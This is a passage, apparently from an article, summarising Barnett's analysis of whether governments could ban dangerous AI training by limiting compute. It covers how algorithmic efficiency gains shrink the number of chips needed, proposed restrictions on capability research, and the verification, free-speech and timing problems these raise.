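The second problem is harder. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP, about 640 H100s running at half their peak speed could do it in a year. Three years later, training an equally capable model in a year would take 166 chips if algorithmic efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or 24 if it improved 3-fold. If it improved 10-fold a year, a single chip could do it in eight months. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

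Governments couldn't safely wait for a dangerous model to appear and then restrict its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the best open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett therefore expects that a ban lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research that improves general capabilities and on methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting many of them for a secret program without anyone noticing.

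Barnett acknowledges several difficulties. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programs, and even a country without a secret program would have to convince its rivals that it had none. Interviews with people would be of little use if AI systems did the research. This last difficulty is more pressing given METR's finding that AI assistance probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

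Another objection to such restrictions is that they would stop a good deal of harmless work, since a method that reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model usually does the same for useful models. In the United States, the restrictions would also raise free speech problems, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. And if researchers stopped publishing their methods, governments would find it harder to tell how fast efficiency was improving, which they would need to know to set the limit.

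The case for restricting research also depends on how fast efficiency would improve under the ban. If the yearly gain fell to between 1.5-fold and 1.6-fold, the rate the LSTM study implies for fixed compute, the number of chips needed to train the dangerous model in a year would take about eight years to fall from 640 to 16, compared with a little over three years at a 3-fold rate. Governments would then have years before they had to decide whether to restrict research, unless automated researchers sped up the search for better methods.
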